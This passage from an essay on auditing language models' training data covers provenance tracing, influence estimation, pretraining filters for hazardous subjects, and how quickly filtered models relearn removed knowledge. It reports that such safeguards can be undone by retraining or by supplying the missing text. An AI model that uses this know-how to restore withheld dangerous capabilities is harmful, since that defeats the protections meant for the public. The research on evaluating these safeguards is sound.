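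A match can show that an impressive answer was partly repetition. When an OLMo model solved a competition problem in combinatorics, the tool found one line of the calculation in the post-training data. If the training data is public, auditors could also check whether any document already connects two facts that a model has combined. Detkov and colleagues could only approximate this check with Wikidata.

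But Liu and colleagues warn against treating a matching document as the cause of an output. A common phrase may appear in thousands of documents, none of which mattered much on its own. To test an early version of the tool, a human expert rated the documents' relevance to 98 responses on a scale from 0 to 3. The top document for each response averaged 1.9, and the top five averaged 1.4.

If the tool finds no match, the model may still have learned the content from a document that worded it differently. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace often failed to rank the true source first for code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupts the match, leaving short fragments that appear in many programs. The same would happen with a mathematical proof that used another paper's idea in different notation.

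### Estimating which documents mattered

Influence estimation doesn't require shared wording. Researchers estimate how much likelier or less likely an output $y$ would become if a document $z$ counted slightly more in training:

$$\text{influence of } z \text{ on } y \approx g_y^\top H^{-1} g_z$$

Here $g_z$ is the direction in which training on the document moves the model's parameters, and $g_y$ is the direction that would make the output more likely. $H$ describes how sharply the training loss rises when the parameters move in each direction. If the two directions agree, the document supported the output, even if the document and the output are in different languages.

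The main obstacle is the computation and storage required. Computing $g_z$ takes about as much work as training on the document once, so covering a whole corpus takes about as much computation as another training run. Storing the results is also impractical. For a model with seven billion parameters, $g_z$ is a list of seven billion numbers, so each document needs 14 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Researchers can compress these lists or study a sample of documents, but Liu and colleagues consider the method intractable for trillions of tokens.

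*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) used a sample of 2.5 billion tokens and two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. The most influential documents often contained the answers to factual questions, but usually not the answers to simple mathematical problems. For those problems, they tended to show how to solve that type of problem, for example with a formula or a piece of code, and the same documents influenced many different answers.

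This is a reason not to judge mathematical ability by searching for answers. The sample also contained only about one token for every 1,800 in OLMo's data, so a study of this size would almost certainly miss a unique document that taught the model something important.

Influence estimates are hard to check. *TRAK* (2023) describes one test that uses questions a model can answer only after further training on a set of abstracts. A method scores well if it retrieves the abstracts that state the relevant fact. But it gets no credit for finding documents that helped indirectly, which are the ones an auditor would have most trouble finding any other way.

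### Removing a subject before training

The most direct way to find out what a set of documents contributes is to train a model without them. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues did this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) with an area of biology that is fairly harmless in itself but related to dangerous work. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. For the strictest filter, they compiled a list of 6,178 technical terms and deleted every document that contained at least two of them, or 8.4% of the pretraining documents.

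| Test | Unfiltered | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|
| Removed subject, choosing among four visible answers | 43.0 | 35.4 |
| Removed subject, each answer scored separately | 36.3 | 24.4 |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1 | 55.5 |

*Accuracy in percent. Guessing would score 25% on the removed subject.*

The filtered model did no better than chance when it couldn't compare the options, so its higher score with visible options may partly reflect clever guessing. O'Brien and colleagues had already dropped 405 questions, about a third of the original test, because three other models could answer them without seeing the question.

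Filtering added less than 1% to the computation for training, even when a second program reviewed the flagged documents. Measuring the effect of filtering is more expensive because each filter requires training a separate model, and the project's pretraining runs came under a computing contract worth $476,000. Developers are unlikely to retrain a frontier model for each subject that worries an auditor.

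Filters also make mistakes. In a mixed set of test documents, the list of terms caught 98% of the relevant ones, but fewer than half of the documents it flagged were relevant. The copying that preserves a technique in human culture also makes it hard to delete from a corpus. If 500 web pages describe the same technique, a filter that catches 98% of them would leave about ten.

Removing individual tokens instead of whole documents would waste less text. Rathi and Radford (2026) did this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored about as well as guessing on two medical exams and showed no noticeable loss in biology. An unfiltered model could have predicted medical text as well as this model with one seven-thousandth of the computation. To match a model trained with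 whole documents removed, it would have needed about one-thirtieth.

Removing single facts can require deleting a lot of training text. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) reports that a model trained on Persian text still scored 30.1% on one measure of recall after a narrow removal. Its score fell to 24.4%, close to the original English model's 24.1%, only when the researchers deleted every sentence that named the fact's subject. Those sentences made up 8.5% of the Persian tokens.

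### Abilities without documents of their own

Even if a filter removes every document about a subject, a model may still learn it from documents about something else. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up basic French although its developers had trained it on English documents, some of which quoted a French phrase or sentence. An auditor who counted only French documents would have missed these quotations.

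Chess allows a cleaner test. A player whose king is under attack is in check and must deal with the threat at once. For *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained models only on games without checks, then showed them positions with a check. In 65% to 68% of games, the legal reply that these models ranked highest was the move actually played, compared with 68% to 71% for models that had learned to answer checks.

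The models had probably learned much of this from ordinary positions, in which players avoid exposing their king. Marosi and Antal also tested pairs of positions with the same two candidate moves, each legal in only one of the positions. The largest model ranked the legal move higher in both positions in 78% of pairs, compared with 93% to 97% for models trained on checks. The missing games therefore made the model less reliable but did not remove the ability.

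A model can also infer a fact that no document contains. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues trained a model on distances between known cities and a city identified only by a code. If the documents put the unknown city about 340 km from London, 880 km from Berlin and 1,050 km from Madrid, only Paris fits. The model could identify the city as Paris and answer further questions about it, without writing out any reasoning. Such inferences were unreliable, especially in smaller models and for complicated patterns.

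In the experiments on invented couples, by contrast, models couldn't combine two facts from separate documents. The difference is probably that training rewards a model for inferring that the city is Paris, because this makes every distance easier to predict. Combining the two facts about a couple didn't make any of the text about the couples easier to predict.

Later models have generalized more broadly from narrow data. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes work in which Betley and colleagues trained a model to give 19th-century names for birds. The model then behaved as if it lived in the 19th century when asked about other things. A filter that looks for documents on a forbidden subject would not flag a list of bird names.

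Models trained only on old books allow a more extreme test, because their training data contains nothing invented since. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present a 13-billion-parameter model they trained on English text from before 1931. They gave models of this kind a few example programs in Python, a programming language from 1991, and 100 attempts at each new problem. The models solved some of the problems. In one case, a model changed a plus sign to a minus in a program that encodes a message, producing one that decodes it.

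That shows an ability the corpus can't have taught directly, but a very small one. Every correct program was either a single simple line or a slight change to an example, and models trained on the modern web did far better. Levine and colleagues found that the older-text models improved slowly with size. The missing documents therefore limited these models, and an auditor would have been roughly right to expect little from the models.

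The same expectation would have failed badly for the frontier models of 2026. Before May, no document contained a disproof of the unit distance conjecture, so no filter could have removed one. An auditor with complete access to the corpus would have found the theorems that the proof uses, along with millions of others that might have combined into other proofs.

### What a missing literature still prevents

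Supporters of data audits can reply that the unit distance proof needed those theorems. Gowers's measure of difficulty, which counts the binary digits of hints a solver needs, gives an idea of how much they matter. If a model would need 40 more digits of hints to do without a body of work, its search becomes about a trillion times longer. A model that had never read any Golod-Shafarevich theory might have reinvented it, but it would have had to redo decades of specialists' work in the course of finding the proof.

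Experimental knowledge is even harder to replace. Reasoning can establish how an untested alloy behaves at high temperature only if the surrounding theory is good enough to predict it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for this kind of precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness. In other researchers' experiments, removing toxic text sometimes made it easier to elicit bad behaviour from models.

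The reply holds as long as nobody supplies the missing text. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered questions on the removed subject well when the relevant passage was in the prompt. A model with web search can find such passages itself, so an audit of its training data can't show the limits of what it will do as an agent. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers could restore the ability for trusted users only, by giving them access to a library of the removed material.

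Anyone who can retrain a filtered model can put the removed knowledge back. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models resisted retraining on about 300 million tokens of text on the removed subject. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, dispute that filtering explains this resistance. In their tests, the difference in resistance between filtered and unfiltered models could disappear or reverse without any change to either model's training data.

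Marosi and Antal measured how quickly a model relearns a subject removed from its training data. They filtered out 97% of the text on Rust, a programming language, from the training data of a seven-billion-parameter model. The model predicted Rust terms correctly 52% of the time, compared with 76% for an unfiltered model at the same stage. When they continued training it on unfiltered data, it closed half of that gap with 2.1% of the tokens that the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy. Before this additional training, 18% of its Rust programs compiled, compared with 45% of the unfiltered model's. After additional training equal to 13% of its original tokens, the figures were 37% and 41%.

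A programmer who knows five languages but not Rust is in a similar position, since they already know most of what Rust requires. This also explains how a filtered model can be thousands of times behind in one sense yet need little training to catch up. Marosi and Antal note that Rathi and Radford's models regained their medical knowledge with less than 0.2% of the tokens used in pretraining, and that this share fell as the models got larger.

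The most worrying result for auditors is that, among models that had not learned a withheld skill and scored close to the minimum on it, the scores barely predicted which models would need less data to learn it. When two such models were compared, the one with the higher score needed less data only 53% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The performance of a similar model with complete data at the same stage was a much better predictor, and ordered 85% of the pairs correctly. Two models can therefore score equally low even though one needs far less data to catch up. In addition to the elicitation already described, an auditor should retrain the model on a little of the missing material and measure how fast it learns.

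Filtering before training still has a clear advantage over trying to erase a skill afterwards. Chess models that had never learned to answer checks needed 5 to 20 times as much data to acquire the skill as models that had learned it and then lost it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that good data for retraining could also cost tens of thousands of dollars. They took their own biology documents and questions from a larger collection that cost over $200,000 to make. Truly dangerous material may be much harder to collect. Filtering can therefore keep a casual misuser from training the ability into a model, but it probably can't stop a well-funded laboratory.

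### Methods that nobody can explain

The documents behind an ability may not show an auditor whether the method is sound. Suppose a model gives instructions for preparing manioc but leaves out a step that some communities include. The auditor searches the training data and finds 40 web pages with the same shortened method. The pages may all derive from one traveller's account, and none gives a reason for any step. The auditor now knows where the model got the method, but not whether the root is safe to eat without the missing step.

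The pages' authors may not know either, since people can pass on a way of preparing manioc or building a faster wheel without knowing why it works. A record of failures would help, but people rarely write down which preparations made somebody ill. The auditor can only find out whether the short method works by having a laboratory test the food.

Some methods in a model's output have no author. If a model completes a long task by taking the most common choice at each step, the people who wrote about each step could vouch for it, but perhaps nobody could explain why the steps work together or warn that two of them interfere.

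In post-training on checked answers, the model learns from its own solutions, which have no human author. Its failed attempts are on record at least for a while, and a developer could keep them along with the reasons for rejecting them. An auditor could use these records to see which variations of a method had already failed, and they would be better evidence than most human traditions leave.

### Records that would help

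An auditor would want to know where each document came from and whether a person or a model wrote it. Without that information, a mistake that started in one chatbot could look like the shared opinion of many independent writers.

Any claim that a model discovered something depends on the dates of its training data. Levine and colleagues tried to exclude all text from after 1930, but an earlier version of their model contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and the current one contains some details of the Second World War. Modern documents can carry the wrong date, and old books can have new introductions or footnotes. *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* notes that the standard version of GPT-1900, another historical model, was also trained on some text from after 1900.

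Auditors can test for such leaks by questioning the model. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) turns 2,344 historical events into questions, and a correct answer about an event after the model's cutoff points to a leak. The test can miss leaked text about earlier events, because a correct answer could have come from a modern history book or from a source written before the cutoff. Scientific discoveries are harder to test, because the auditor must also decide whether the model worked out the result or read it.

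Records of duplication should give the number of copies before the developer removed any, and show which pages were copied from which, because an auditor estimating skill denoising needs to count independent opinions instead of pages. Records of filtering should state the rule, the amount removed and the filter's error rates. O'Brien and colleagues published all of these, though they withheld the removed documents as a precaution. Public records can't include everything a filter removed, because a complete archive would make dangerous material easy to find.

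Commercial developers disclose much less. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that several mentioned filtering harmful content from pretraining data, but none gave precise details of what or how much they removed, how they removed it, or how they checked the result. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal data, but it also gives no amounts or error rates. It leaves filters for specific harms to future work.

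Developers could help auditors without publishing their data. Liu and colleagues' tool works for any model whose provider holds the full training data, so a company could run it privately and let auditors send queries. Auditors could then find out how many documents mention a technique, when the earliest one appeared and whether any of them connects two particular facts. The provider would still control the index, so auditors would need a way to confirm that it covered all the training data.
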